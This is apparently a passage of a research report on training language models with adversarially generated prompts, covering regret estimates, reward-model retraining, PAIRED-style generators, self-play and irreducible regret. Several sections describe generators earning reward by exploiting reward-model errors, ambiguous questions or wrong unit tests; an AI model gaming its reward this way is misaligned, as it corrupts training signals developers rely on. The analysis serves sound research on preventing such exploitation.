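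Averaging repeated scores of the same response helps only if the scores vary, and a reward model that outputs one number normally returns the same number each time. Averaging is more useful when a language model samples a rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled ratings from each of two language model judges. If the sampling errors are independent, this reduces the random error in each judge's score by a factor of about 3.2, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias.

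Writing and scoring a new set of responses removes many prompts whose scores had a large range only by chance. Among prompts with equally good responses and the same error size s, about one in twenty will have a range above 4.03s by chance, but the expected range for six new responses is 2.53s. This second check cannot distinguish a prompt that is scored erratically from one whose responses really differ in quality, because both will tend to have a large range again.

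### Retraining the reward model

New comparisons on the generator's prompts can correct errors that all members of an ensemble share. They may be especially useful where the reward model has little relevant data. In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 10 to 100 raises the limit set by the data from 2.47σ to 3.26σ. Adding 90 comparisons to 10,000 would barely change the limit.

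Training longer on the old comparisons does not replace collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same data gave no higher gold score than one pass, while four times as much data gave a substantially higher score. The new labels also need to come from people or a more reliable model, because labels from the old reward model would repeat its errors.

Retraining the reward model changes the game between solver and generator. The curator computed its old regret estimates with the previous reward model, so it must rescore its buffer. For a buffer of 3,200 prompts with six stored responses each, that means scoring 19,200 responses. If the solver has also changed since it wrote them, accurate estimates require new responses too. Retraining less often keeps the target more stable but gives the generator longer to exploit each error.

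### Which prompts are worth a human label

Human labels are expensive, so developers might ask people to label the prompts with the highest estimated regret. This would expose cases such as prompt C, where the reward model gives very different scores to responses that people would find no real difference between. But the estimate may also be high because the reward model is clearly right that the solver failed, and a human label would then add no information.

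Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret to choose what to ask a person. In their problem, the environment is known but the reward function is not. The available information only limits it to a set R of possible reward functions. They choose the policy f that solves

min over f, max over r in R, max over g: r·g − r·f,

where r·f is the value of policy f under reward function r, and g is an alternative policy. The adversary thus chooses the reward function, whereas PAIRED's adversary chooses the environment. Dennis and colleagues also point out that this earlier work relies on analytical methods that do not scale to deep learning.

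The method starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing the next question:

- "Halve largest gap" asks about the reward with the widest interval.
- "Current solution" multiplies each interval's width by how often the chosen policy f, or the adversary's alternative g, uses that state and action. It asks about the reward with the largest product.

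On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second rule reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. The first rule reduced the intervals to 15.6 per cent of their original width but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the second rule brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards. Much of the reward function can therefore remain unknown without affecting the choice of policy.

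The same reasoning shows why training and labelling may need different prompts. In the hypothetical example below, each prompt has two possible responses, and the solver currently always gives the first. An interval gives the range of possible true scores.

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Estimated regret, using midpoints | Minimax regret before a label | Minimax regret after a label |
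|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The solver should learn to give the second response on prompts D and E, and no label is needed to establish that. Both scores on prompt E are uncertain, but the second response is better in every possible case.

By contrast, prompt F has an estimated regret of zero, so eva would not select it, but the second response could be better or worse than the first by up to 0.5. Without more information, the safest policy gives each response half the time and risks a regret of up to 0.25. If a person says which response is better, the solver can always give that one, which removes the risk. A developer should therefore train on D and E and have a person label F.

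To apply this to a large set of prompts, a developer could use an ensemble of reward models as the set of possible reward functions. For each prompt, the system would look for the response that beats the solver's usual one by the most under any member of the ensemble. It would request a label if other members ranked the two responses in the opposite order. This would find prompt F if the members disagreed about it, but it would miss errors that they all share, so the developer would still need to label some randomly chosen prompts to catch those.

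People also give less reliable answers than this method assumes. Regan and Boutilier treat each answer as correct and leave noisy answers to future work, but InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed. A close decision may therefore need several labels.

The value of each label also depends on how much it reveals about other prompts. *Reviving The Classics* raises the possibility that rewards change so sharply between prompts that a model's learning on one does not transfer to another. In that case, each label would correct the scores on only one prompt, and a generator could write new prompts much faster than people could label them.

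## Training a language model to write the prompts

The rewriter in eva follows fixed instructions, so it never learns which kinds of rewriting expose a weakness in the solver. A generator trained on a reward can learn this and keep adapting as the solver improves. But training the generator is a second learning problem, and in mazes and car racing it has often been harder than training the solver.

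### Failures in mazes and car racing

PAIRED's generator receives no reward until it has finished a level and both the solver and the antagonist have played it. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that in the maze environment the generator sets more than 169 parameters for a single reward. The reward does not indicate which walls made the level useful. The reward for a given level also changes as the two agents learn, so the generator is always adapting to earlier versions of them.

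One result is entropy collapse, in which the generator's choices become nearly deterministic before training ends and it keeps building versions of the same few levels. In mazes with up to 60 walls, PAIRED's levels became sparser as training went on.

Training failed differently in car racing. The early tracks happened to favour the antagonist, and the solver fell behind. Simple tracks were then enough to produce high regret, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps, the solver still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist had mastered with the same algorithm and the same training data. The solver could raise its score by driving as the antagonist does, so this state is not an equilibrium. PAIRED's theorems therefore do not apply to it, and they give no reason to expect training to escape it.

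### Repairs and their measured effects

Adding replay to PAIRED greatly improved its car-racing score, though not enough to match training on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to combining a generator that slowly learns to make new levels with a curator that switches quickly among old ones.

Mediratta and colleagues instead changed how the agents were trained. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Behavioural cloning adds a term that pulls the solver's action probabilities towards the antagonist's, so the solver can copy a solution it failed to find. The table shows the average share of trials solved in 12 test mazes, after training on mazes with 25 walls.

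| Training method | Trials solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| PLR⊥ | 64% |

Cloning helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, possibly because it makes the two agents alike and so shrinks the score gap that the generator learns from. In car racing, a version where each agent also cloned the other beat PLR⊥ by a clear margin over ten training runs. In the mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. The bonus is therefore the more reliable fix, while cloning seems to help mainly where the solver would otherwise fall behind.

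Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, avoid training the generator on regret at all. They first train a diffusion model, which produces a level by removing noise step by step, on 10 million random mazes. They then leave it unchanged and steer each step towards higher estimated regret. The aim is to sample level θ with probability

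Λ(θ) ∝ u(θ) · exp(ω · Regret(π, θ)),

where u is the uniform distribution over levels and ω sets the strength of the steering. To estimate regret, a second network predicts the distribution of the solver's returns on a level, and the algorithm subtracts the mean of that distribution from the mean of its upper tail. A level on which the network predicts certain failure therefore gets an estimate of zero, as with best minus mean.

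This method solved 85 per cent of trials in 12 test mazes, compared with 72 per cent for ACCEL and 63 per cent for the same diffusion model without steering. It matched ACCEL's 72 per cent when trained with half as many environment steps, which equalises the number of policy updates. The gain over the unsteered model is strong evidence that regret helps when the generator can already produce a wide range of mazes. PAIRED's levels, by contrast, clustered in one small region of a plot of all the generated mazes.

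Mead and colleagues address the sparse reward. Their generator builds only the part of the level that the solver is about to see, and each building step receives the share of estimated regret that accrues before the next one:

reward for a building step = (1/T) · Σ G_t,

where G_t is the regret estimate at solver step t, T is the length of the episode, and the sum covers the solver's steps up to the next building step. Parts of the level that the solver never visits no longer add noise. Mead and colleagues report that this generator matches or exceeds replay methods in small environments and does substantially better in large ones. It depends on their own regret estimate, since the two common ones did poorly as direct training targets. The generator can also react to the solver's moves, whereas the one in PAIRED's theorems fixes every parameter in advance.

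The last repair has no obvious counterpart for a single prompt, because the solver sees the whole text before it responds. It could apply to a conversation in which the generator writes each user message after seeing the previous reply. Steering a pretrained generator carries over more directly. If a language model writes prompts to maximise regret under a KL penalty of weight β_G, the known formula for the optimum under such a penalty gives

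Λ(x) ∝ Λ_base(x) · exp(Regret(x)/β_G).

This is the diffusion model's target with the base model's prompts in place of uniform random levels.

### Rewarding intermediate difficulty

*Self-Questioning Language Models* trains one language model as both generator and solver. The generator receives a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. The solver answers it four times. There is no answer key, so the majority answer is treated as correct, and each answer that matches it scores 1. The generator's reward is 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. It is 0 if all four agree, which suggests the question is too easy, or if all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

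For programming, the generator also writes five unit tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should produce. The solver's score is the share of tests its program passes. The generator's reward is 1 if the program passes some tests but not all.

Both rewards fall under learnability. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* likewise describes the method as targeting a difficulty "sweet spot". The topic instruction is the main constraint on what the generator writes, and it needed some adjustment by hand. The paper acknowledges that the method has no safeguard to ensure questions are reasonable, safe or relevant.

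The table gives test accuracy in per cent for models with 3 billion parameters. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for answer format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Generator never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Generator updated every 10 steps | 95.1 | 54.6 | 32.4 |
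| Generator updated every 5 steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |
| Generator updated every step | 93.7 | 55.6 | 37.5 |

The solver improves a great deal, but most of the improvement in the first two columns also appears when the generator is never trained. On linear equations, rewarding only the format of the answer produces 11.3 of the 16 points gained. Training the generator matters most in programming, where updating it every 5 steps adds 4.8 points over a fixed generator. That is about six of the 123 test problems, and updating every 10 steps did slightly worse than never updating. The paper reports the best accuracy that each run reached during training, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates. The results show that a model can learn from its own questions, but they are only weak evidence that training the generator helps.

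### Rewarding low scores

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended instructions and a reward model. One model again acts as both generator and solver, and writes prompts when it receives a special instruction. If V(x) is the average score of the solver's responses to prompt x, the generator's reward is −V(x). This is maximin training, since the generator is rewarded for finding the prompts with the lowest scores, whether or not a better response exists. The generator's update compares average scores between prompts, so it depends on a constant in each prompt's scores that preference data leave undetermined.

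A KL penalty on the generator discourages meaningless strings of words, but it was not always enough. In some experiments the game still degenerated, and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, from 0 to 7, which the original model gives to each prompt and response together. The generator's reward becomes −V(x) + V_Q(x), where V_Q(x) is the average of this second score. The solver also receives the second score, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

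The published sample prompts resemble the walled-off mazes that maximin produces. After 500 iterations, the generator's prompt is a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, the prompt calls for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses to the last two prompts both begin with a warning that the task may be impossible. Three samples do not establish a trend, but the generator's reward is higher when the solver scores low on tasks like these.

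The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and measured win rates against the base model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. The base model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, because ties count separately. Ordinary GRPO on Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset, gave a win rate of 40.9 per cent. Self-play without any training prompts gave 40.1 per cent, or 40.6 with the second score. When self-play started from the GRPO model, the win rate fell to 40.0 per cent without the second score and rose to 43.1 with it. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the 2.2-point rise is close to the sampling error. Performance on ordinary chatbot queries declined, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to the orderly style of the generated prompts.

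Self-play nearly matched training on an existing dataset, which is impressive because maximin does nothing to prevent impossible prompts. The second score may have partly prevented them, but it also creates an odd incentive. Five of its seven criteria assess the response, as the reward model does, so the generator is rewarded for prompts whose responses the reward model rates low and the original model rates high. Such prompts may reflect only a difference in how the two models rate responses.

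Later systems use other rewards, such as INFUSER's influence score, or none at all. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for designing tasks. After each round of training, the solver reads a summary of its failures and chooses new settings for a program that generates path-finding puzzles. On puzzles with three moving agents, 51.7 per cent of its solutions were valid, compared with 40.4 per cent for a solver trained on randomly chosen settings. The trained solver also chose better settings than the original model did. A generator can thus adapt by reading about failures, information that eva's rewriter lacks. However, a puzzle program leaves much less room for bad tasks than free text does.

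### Rewarding the gap between two solvers

Unlike PAIRED, none of these systems rewards its generator for the gap between two solvers' scores. To do so, a system could have the solver and an antagonist each write several responses to every prompt. A checker or reward model would score the responses, and the generator's reward would be the antagonist's average score minus the solver's.

If the antagonist stays fixed, the generator and solver play a two-player game that is zero-sum apart from the KL penalty. PAIRED's condition that the generator and antagonist respond jointly is then unnecessary. Ignoring the penalty, the solver at equilibrium minimizes its largest shortfall against this antagonist. If some solver can match the antagonist on every prompt, the equilibrium solver also does at least as well as the antagonist on every prompt. This does not guarantee that it succeeds on solvable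 prompts where the antagonist fails.

The choice of antagonist determines what the gap measures. The success rates below are invented for illustration, except those for the best of 16 attempts, which are calculated from the solver's own rate, assuming a perfect checker.

| Prompt | Solver | Stronger model | Solver, best of 16 | Solver with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
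| Problem within reach | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Hard problem | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Question about a rare fact | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Question that omits a needed fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the antagonist is a stronger model, regret measures how far the solver falls short of that model. The generator would then detect the hard problem, which estimates from the solver's own responses mostly miss. But the largest gap in this column is on the rare fact, where the stronger model may just remember more. If the solver is too small to store such facts, training can't close the gap, and the generator can keep writing trivia questions.

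When the antagonist is the best of the solver's 16 attempts, regret is the gap between the solver's typical response and the best one it can already find by searching. This gap is largest on the problem within the solver's reach. But this antagonist changes with the solver, so the argument for a fixed antagonist no longer applies. If the solver always fails a prompt, there is no gap. Using a reward model to pick the best attempt would also add that model's errors.

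When the antagonist is given a hint, such as the first step of a solution, regret measures how much the hint helps. The antagonist otherwise has the same knowledge and capacity as the solver, so the solver is more likely to be able to close the gap. But if the generator also writes the hint, it can leave an essential fact out of the prompt and put it in the hint. For example, the prompt "What did the customer order?" with the hint "soup" produces the largest possible gap but teaches the solver nothing. The hint should therefore come from a separate process that sees only the prompt.

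A developer could also reward the generator with the smallest of the three gaps. The reward would then be zero for both unsuitable questions, 0.50 for the problem within reach, and only 0.14 for the hard problem. Each prompt would need responses from all three antagonists.

Experiments in mazes give reason for caution about any such design. Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing PAIRED's generator with random edits, using the performance gap between the two agents to decide which levels to keep. This did worse than ACCEL, which makes the same kind of edits but scores levels by positive value loss. However, both of their agents were trained from scratch, while a language model developer can start with an antagonist that is already competent.

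### Ill-posed prompts that still earn a reward

An unsolvable maze gives every agent the same score, but a badly written question can produce varied scores indefinitely. The answer to "What is 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2)?", for example, is 16 or 1 depending on how one reads the notation. If the solver gives each answer half the time, four attempts disagree with probability 1 − 2 · 0.5⁴ = 0.875, so the expected reward in *Self-Questioning Language Models* is 0.875. The expected reward for a clear question that the solver gets right 90 per cent of the time is about 0.34. Training on the majority answer will eventually make the solver stick to one reading, but the generator can then produce another ambiguous question.

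In one of the paper's examples, the generator writes 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. The expression equals about 235.69, but the solver drops the fraction from the division and answers 235. If other attempts keep the decimals, the generator is rewarded for a disagreement about rounding.

Wrong unit tests cause a worse problem, because the generator can keep earning the full reward however good the solver becomes. Suppose the generator writes an easy task with four correct tests and one wrong one. A correct program passes four of the five, so the generator receives the full reward every time. If no program can pass all five tests, true regret is zero, and the generator would earn nothing from this task under a regret reward.

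The most reliable check is to compute the answer independently. For programming tasks, a developer can run a reference program to produce the expected outputs, which removes wrong tests as long as the reference program is correct. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a weaker check, in which the agent briefly plays each generated level and the system discards code that crashes. This misses levels with an impossible goal. Neither check is available for open-ended prompts, so a separate model would have to judge whether the request is clear and possible to fulfil.

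A filter with fixed rules restricts the game to a smaller set of prompts, and PAIRED's theorems still apply to the prompts that pass. The filter's mistakes matter more when the generator is trained. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts are ill-posed, and the filter accepts every good prompt and 1 per cent of the bad ones. About one accepted prompt in 900 is then bad. If those bad prompts earn a high reward, a trained generator can learn to write only prompts of that kind.

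A filter that depends on the solver changes the game. If the filter drops every prompt the solver has never solved, as Mead and colleagues do with levels, the solver can reach an equilibrium in which it still always fails a solvable prompt.

Quality scores lie between these cases. Suppose the generator maximises average regret plus a term C that depends only on the prompts it writes. The solver cannot affect C, so the two players' interests remain exactly opposed. If C differs by at most B between any two generators, then at equilibrium

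worst-case regret ≤ R* + B,

where R* is the smallest worst-case regret any solver can achieve. None of the papers above states this bound, but the proof is short. A minimax-regret solver limits the generator's total to R* plus the highest value of C, so the equilibrium solver does too. The generator could always write only the solver's worst prompt, and would then receive that prompt's regret plus at least the lowest value of C.

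A clarity score that adds between 0 and 0.2 to the generator's reward therefore raises the limit on worst-case regret by at most 0.2. This result does not apply to the second score in language self-play, because that score also depends on the response. A judge that keeps learning is even harder to analyse, because each change in its scores changes the game that the generator and solver are playing. *J-Zero* (2026) includes the judge in the same self-training process as the generator and solver.

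### Collapse onto a few templates

A generator can also write valid prompts that are nearly all alike. Against a given solver, a generator that maximises average regret gains nothing from variety, because it can do as well by always writing the prompt with the highest regret. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a generator can succeed by adjusting a single difficulty parameter. The solver cannot keep improving on that one task, so learning eventually stops while the generator's reward stays high.

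A generator rewarded for intermediate difficulty can earn nearly the maximum reward throughout training while the solver practises only one skill. For example, it can generate multiplication problems with three-digit numbers until the solver masters them, then move to four digits, and so on.

Asking a model for variety does not reliably produce it. In one experiment in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the generator wrote 6,400 questions before training, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were less varied than those it wrote one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

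The entropy bonus that helped in mazes is also less useful for text, because it rewards varied wording as much as varied tasks. A generator that words a single task in 1,000 equally likely ways has an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while one that sets 100 equally likely tasks, each with a single wording, has an entropy of 4.6 nats.

A penalty on similar tasks is better targeted. A developer could group prompts by task and subtract λ times the probability that two randomly chosen prompts fall in the same group. This term depends only on the generator's prompts and varies by at most λ, so by the bound above it adds at most λ to worst-case regret. The grouping has to put paraphrases together, or the generator can avoid the penalty by rewording the same task.

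The KL penalty on the generator helps with both failures, since the base model writes mostly sensible prompts on many subjects. It also discourages the drift away from ordinary language that *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* expects from long self-play without human data. The cost is weaker protection on unusual prompts. If the base model writes some family of prompts with probability q, the generator can restrict itself to that family at a penalty of β_G · log(1/q). The proof of the bound then limits the solver's average regret on the family to

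R* + β_G · log(1/q).

With β_G = 0.1, the extra term is 0.46 for a family that makes up one prompt in 100. For a family that makes up one in a million, it is 1.38, which is more than the range of a pass-or-fail score, so the guarantee is vacuous for that family.

Fixed quotas avoid this problem for topics that a developer can name in advance. Suppose each topic receives a set share of the prompts and the generator maximises regret within it. The worst regret on a topic with share w is then at most R*/w, by the same argument that gave the limit R*/p for eva's mix of prompts. A topic with a tenth of the prompts could have regret up to ten times R*, the smallest achievable worst-case regret. Quotas do not prevent collapse within a topic, so the generator could still write only one kind of algebra problem.

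*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* reserves 20 per cent of each training update for the target environment. A language model's training could similarly reserve a fixed share of each update for real user prompts. This would keep some training on ordinary requests even if the generator collapsed, but it would not make the generated prompts more varied.

Detecting collapse requires measurements that the generator cannot influence. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang and colleagues warn that solvers, generators and judges may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. They recommend separately evaluating the solver's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its training tasks. For a prompt generator, a developer could track the number of distinct tasks in each batch and have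 people check a random sample for ambiguity. The developer could also test the solver on human-written prompts that are never used in training, to see whether rising rewards reflect broader ability.

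## Cases where worst-case regret directs training to the wrong prompts

Even if a generator could measure regret without sampling noise or reward-model error, training on the prompts with the highest regret could be a mistake, because high regret does not always mean that the solver can improve. If a prompt leaves out a fact that determines the right response, no solver can respond well in every case.

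### Regret that no policy can remove

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other. Reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores −1. An agent that turns at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. Any other policy has a higher regret in one of them. This is called irreducible regret because no single policy can remove it when levels that need different behaviour look the same.

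The generator can also build ordinary mazes, where success scores 0.9 and failure scores 0. One policy could solve them all, but regret there never exceeds 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up producing only the two T-mazes, each half the time, even if the agent cannot solve any ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds, but it only limits regret to 1 on each level, and an agent that fails every ordinary maze stays within that limit.

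The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose users of two different spreadsheet programs ask, "How do I change the date format?", and a response can explain only one program. Instructions for the user's own program score 1, and instructions for the other score 0. This creates two levels with the same text but different scoring rules. If the solver explains the first program with probability q, its regret is 1 − q for users of the first program and q for users of the second. The larger regret is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when q is 0.5.

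If there is also a clear prompt on which the solver has a regret of 0.3 that training could reduce to zero, the generator never chooses it, because the ambiguous prompt has a regret of 0.5. The solver's regret on the clear prompt could even rise to 0.5 before the generator would choose it. Choosing by learnability would not help. If the clear prompt is pass-or-fail, its learnability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while each version of the ambiguous prompt has the maximum, 0.25.

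### Refining the objective

Beukman and colleagues propose a refined objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which amounts to playing the game in rounds. The first round is the ordinary game. In the second, a new generator maximises regret over the levels that the first generator did not choose. The policy must behave as before in every situation that can arise on the levels already chosen, but it can change its behaviour anywhere else. The rounds continue until generators have chosen every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy keeps its minimax-regret guarantee and its regret on the levels already chosen, and that no round raises the largest regret among the remaining levels.

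Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates this with a single policy and several PLR⊥ buffers. It fills one buffer for a fixed number of steps and then starts another, which rejects any level that the agent cannot distinguish from levels in earlier buffers. It also updates the policy only on the parts of an episode that differ from those earlier levels.

The experiments used exact regret. When the generator could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to other mazes and did better. In another game, the agent picks one of 64 levers, and the generator decides whether to reveal the correct one. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one −1 if the answer is visible, or 10 and −10 if it is hidden. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is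 hidden, whereas regret is at most 2 when it is visible. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed to use the answer when it was visible. ReMiDi did equally well on hidden answers and always chose correctly when the answer was visible.

In a robotics test, some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not identify. ReMiDi averaged a higher return than PLR⊥ on ordinary walking for all four robots. For a four-legged robot, the averages were 257 for ReMiDi and −50 for PLR⊥.

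These results show that stagnation can ruin training, but not that it often does. Beukman and colleagues designed the environments to have high irreducible regret, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to existing methods measuring regret imperfectly, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

ReMiDi's main practical difficulty is that it must know whether an earlier level could have produced the same episode. For single prompts this is easy, since it only has to compare two texts. The difficulty is that an ambiguous question has many wordings. After ReMiDi removes "How do I change the date format?", a new generator could choose "What's the way to switch how dates look?", which has the same irreducible regret. A developer would have to remove prompts by meaning. A neural network also cannot hold its old responses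 fixed while it learns new ones, so the developer would need to keep checking the removed prompts. (Both points are inferences from the algorithm.)

### When one score hides a conflict between users

Stagnation on the date-format prompt requires a separate scoring rule for each kind of user, such as an answer key or a simulated user with a known program. A single reward model sees only the prompt and the response. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove an identity that makes the difference clear. For any mixture of levels,

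average regret = (best average score of any one policy − solver's average score) + irreducible regret.

If half the users have each program, the solver's average regret is 0.5, all of it irreducible. A reward model that averages over users gives both responses the same score, so the estimated regret is zero. The generator then moves on to the clear prompt, which avoids stagnation, but the scores don't show that half the users get the wrong instructions.

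*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's preferences but is not part of the reward model's input. It proves that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by Borda count rather than by an average in the usual sense. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to the alternatives, with a comparison against itself counting as one half.

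The example below, constructed for this report, adds a longer response that covers both programs. Half the users have one program and half have the other, and each user prefers the response worth more to them.

| Response | Value to users of program 1 | Value to users of program 2 | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains program 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explains program 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
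| Explains both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Users split evenly on every comparison. For instance, users of program 1 prefer the first response to the third, and users of program 2 prefer the third. All three responses therefore receive the same reward score, and the generator measures no regret. But the third response is worth 0.3 more on average, so the reward model hides regret that the solver could have removed. The scores also depend on which other responses were compared. If the data include a vague response worth 0.5 to everyone, the Borda count of the third response rises to 0.625 while the first two stay at 0.5.

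An uneven split can be worse, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, even though this is only slightly more convenient for the majority and is a serious loss for the students who need the money.

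Their proposed remedy is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of values for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The visible text explained 53 per cent of the variation in value for the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for the two halves separately. A generator could use such a model to flag prompts on which people disagree. The model would still need informative comparisons, because if every pair splits evenly, as in the table, a narrow distribution fits the data as well as a wide one.

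### Asking the user

A clarifying question can reduce regret that would otherwise be irreducible. The solver can satisfy both kinds of user by asking which program they have and then explaining that one. Suppose the extra turn lowers the reward by 0.1. The solver's regret on the ambiguous prompt is then 0.1 for either kind of user, which is less than the 0.3 on the clear prompt, so the generator switches to the clear prompt.

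For this to work, training has to reward a clarifying question according to the answers it leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference labels discourage questions, because annotators compare an incomplete exchange with a complete answer. In their alternative, simulated users reply to the question, the model answers, and each user checks whether the answer is the one they expected. They prefer the response that satisfies more users, and break ties in favour of the direct answer so that the model does not ask needlessly.

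The test used 1,960 short factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers on average. The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. F1 measures how well the model's answers match the accepted ones.

| Training | Model turns | F1, unambiguous | F1, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, labels from an ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
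| Always asks, labels from simulated conversations | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels from simulated conversations | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 |

Labels from whole conversations clearly produce better clarifying questions than the ordinary reward model does. The gain over direct answers is less convincing as evidence about ambiguity, because it is almost as large on unambiguous questions (11.7 points) as on ambiguous ones (12.5). Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible reason is that the simulated user knows the expected answer. The experiment discards replies that contain this answer, but a reply can still narrow it down without stating it. A real user who doesn't know the answer could not do this.

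*SpeakRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the same problem, using 25,000 synthetic conversations and a language model that grades the clarifying questions. It reports higher task success in shorter conversations, but notes that designing a reward for when and what to ask remains difficult. When the model can ask clarifying questions, each level from a prompt generator becomes a conversation, so the developer has to supply a simulated user along with the prompt.

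### When the curriculum changes the best response

A generator that controls facts hidden from the solver can change how often they occur in training, and so teach the solver a response that is wrong in deployment. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

In their simplest test, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot see which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana 10, and the apple is correct 70 per cent of the time. Always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77 per cent. A curriculum that makes the apple correct more often than that rewards the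 agent for choosing it, even though the banana earns more at the actual rate of 70 per cent.

PLR⊥ kept switching which fruit was more common to maximise regret, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on random levels did somewhat better but struggled to get through the rooms. Agents did best when PLR⊥ chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true rate, a method Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding.

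PLR⊥ failed here mainly because training never converged. The regret target itself contributed little. A calculation from the same numbers gives a minimax-regret policy that picks the banana 10 times in 13 and earns 2.79 on average, only 7 per cent less than the best policy.

Naive grounding stops the generator from giving extra practice on rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues' main method, SAMPLR, allows that practice but corrects what the agent learns from it. They tested it in a car-racing task with invisible ice.

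1. PLR⊥ picks a track, which may have much more ice than usual.
2. The agent chooses an action based on what it sees on that track.
3. A second simulator copies the car's current state and redraws the ice, using the true probability of ice given everything the agent has observed so far.
4. The agent learns from the reward and the next state in the second simulator.

The agent therefore encounters the situations that icy tracks produce, but learns the best action given how common ice really is. The table shows average returns on Formula One tracks.

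| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% of tiles on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

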